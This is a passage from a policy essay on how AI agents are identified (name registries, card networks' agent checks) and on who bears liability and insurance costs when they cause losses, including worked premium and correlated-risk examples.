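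Operators must register a new version whenever they change an agent's software or capabilities. The log proves which version someone declared and when, but not that the agent is running that version. Courtney and colleagues leave such proof to future work. Sine (2026) writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that businesses can check whether an agent's software matches its registered version, but the specification does not yet support that claim. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and helped write the standard.

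Sine also imagines a supplier that buys a purchasing agent, keeps its name and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. Under the draft, the authority must revoke a registration when it detects that control of the domain has changed. But if the supplier bought the company that owned the domain, the registered owner might not change.

The service records registrations but not conduct, and leaves ratings to outside services. Those services could keep one history for a domain across all its versions or, if operators supply a company identifier, combine the histories of all of each operator's agents. An operator who goes back to older software must register it under a new version number, so a rating service would have to recognise the old software before it could restore the old record.

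Payment networks run checks known as "know your agent". PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* describes them as establishing which agent is acting, who authorised it and within what limits. According to VentureBeat, Visa vets each shopping agent and gives it its own key. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the agent signs each request. The signature includes a session identifier and a time, and is tied to one merchant and one purpose so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere. The agent can also pass on details that identify the customer.

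Mastercard also registers agents before they can pay, as Fourez (2025) explains in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*. Merchants can receive a record of the customer's request, including the basket's contents and a spending limit, which may help settle a dispute. In September 2026 the two networks and Ant International began work on shared rules for identifying agents (Digital Transactions, 2026). Electronic Payments International reports that each will still decide for itself which agents to accept.

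| | Instance | Configuration | Operator | Developer | History of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance identifiers | Yes | Optional details | Optional | Optional | Optional, at several levels |
| Agent Name Service | No | Declared version only | Whoever controls the domain | No | Left to outside services |
| Card networks' checks | Session identifier (Visa) | No | Approved agent and its customer | Only if it also runs the agent | Purchase records, no conduct score |
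| A-corp | Token used for the act | No | Company and its owners | No | Signed acts |

The merchant usually receives the name of whoever offers or authorises the agent. Only the 2024 proposal is meant to link a session to incidents elsewhere involving the same model version.

### Who pays today

Someone can be liable for an agent's conduct without the agent becoming a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay propose attributing an AI system's conduct to its developer, deployer, integrator or user without giving the system any legal status.

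A Canadian tribunal did much the same in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline, which operated the chatbot, to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal did not consider whether a developer should have shared the cost.

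If the chatbot had been an A-corp, it would have been a separate legal entity, and Air Canada's argument would have been less far-fetched. The rules on agents' authority would probably still have bound the airline to what the chatbot told customers, because the airline had let it answer them.

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, so a developer and an operator can each blame the other.

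Contracts often decide in advance how developers and operators split a loss. Developers commonly cap their liability to business customers at about a year's fees. If an operator pays $2,000 a month and a flaw in the model's weights causes a $500,000 loss, the operator could recover at most $24,000 from the developer. It would bear the other $476,000, even though only the developer can fix the weights.

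European law will put more of the cost on developers. A revised directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It can make the maker of a defective component liable without proof of carelessness. Only private individuals can claim compensation under it, for injury and certain property losses, so a company in PocketOS's position would still depend on its contracts.

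### What a good record is worth to an insurer

An insurer could base an operator's premiums on its record. Suppose agents cause an average of one claim per 10,000 tasks, and each claim costs $1,000. The average cost is then $100 per 1,000 tasks. The insurer would combine this average with the operator's own results, giving those results more weight as they accumulate. If operators' claim rates typically differ from the average by one claim per 10,000 tasks, the method used earlier for successive model versions would give the two equal weight once the operator's agents had completed 10,000 tasks.

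| Operator's record | Weight on its own results | Price per 1,000 tasks, before the insurer's costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $100 |
| 200 tasks, no claims | 2% | $98 |
| 10,000 tasks, no claims | 50% | $50 |
| 10,000 tasks, three claims | 50% | $200 |
| 90,000 tasks, no claims | 90% | $10 |

Small operators earn almost no discount from a clean record, so an insurer would need to inspect their configurations too. It could then charge less for an agent that cannot permanently delete data, even if the agent has no history. The insurer would also need to ask who owns each new company. Otherwise, the operator paying $200 could halve its bill by returning as a new company.

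Compulsory insurance could help with the A-corp that had only $100,000. If its policy covered the full $1 million and the insurer could see whether it took the $5,000 precaution, taking the precaution would lower the premium by about $20,000. If the insurer couldn't see this, the A-corp would have even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer would pay for the harm. Insurers usually deal with this problem by making customers pay part of each loss.

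Some insurers have begun to offer such cover. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that insurers at Lloyd's of London were backing policies from Armilla, a Canadian start-up, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. A single mistake would not trigger a payout, but a fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% might, so the insurer needs a record of how well the tool worked at the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in July 2025, tests agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for them. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced cover based on that standard.

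Other insurers have been moving to exclude AI-related claims. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drew up an exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An operator's ordinary business insurance may therefore not cover its agents.

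### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurers worry more about one mistake causing losses at many companies at once than about a single expensive mistake. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the paper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's error that caused thousands of losses at once.

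Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects ten claims a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 25 in a year is below one in 10,000, so $25 million would almost always be enough to pay a year's claims.

Now suppose that all the operators use the same model, and that half of each operator's risk comes from a fault in its weights that would affect all of them at once. The insurer still expects about ten claims a year on average, but in one year out of 200 the fault appears and the insurer owes $1 billion. If keeping money in reserve costs 5% a year, holding $1 billion adds $50,000 to each operator's annual premium, compared with $1,250 for holding $25 million. Expected claims cost about $10,000 per operator in both cases.

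Software has already caused a loss of this kind. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost America's largest companies $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of that.

Spreading policies across models would reduce the loss from a single fault. With 200 operators on each of five models, one fault would cost $200 million. But nearly all the agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues relied on three model families, and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share many mistakes. An insurer may not know which model a customer's agent uses, since most of the identifiers above don't record it.

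Insurers could instead cover operators for their own mistakes and leave faults in the model's weights to the developer, who can fix them for everyone. Operators' premiums would then reflect their own records. This would require investigators to establish which kind of fault caused each loss, and the developer to be liable for more than a year's fees.
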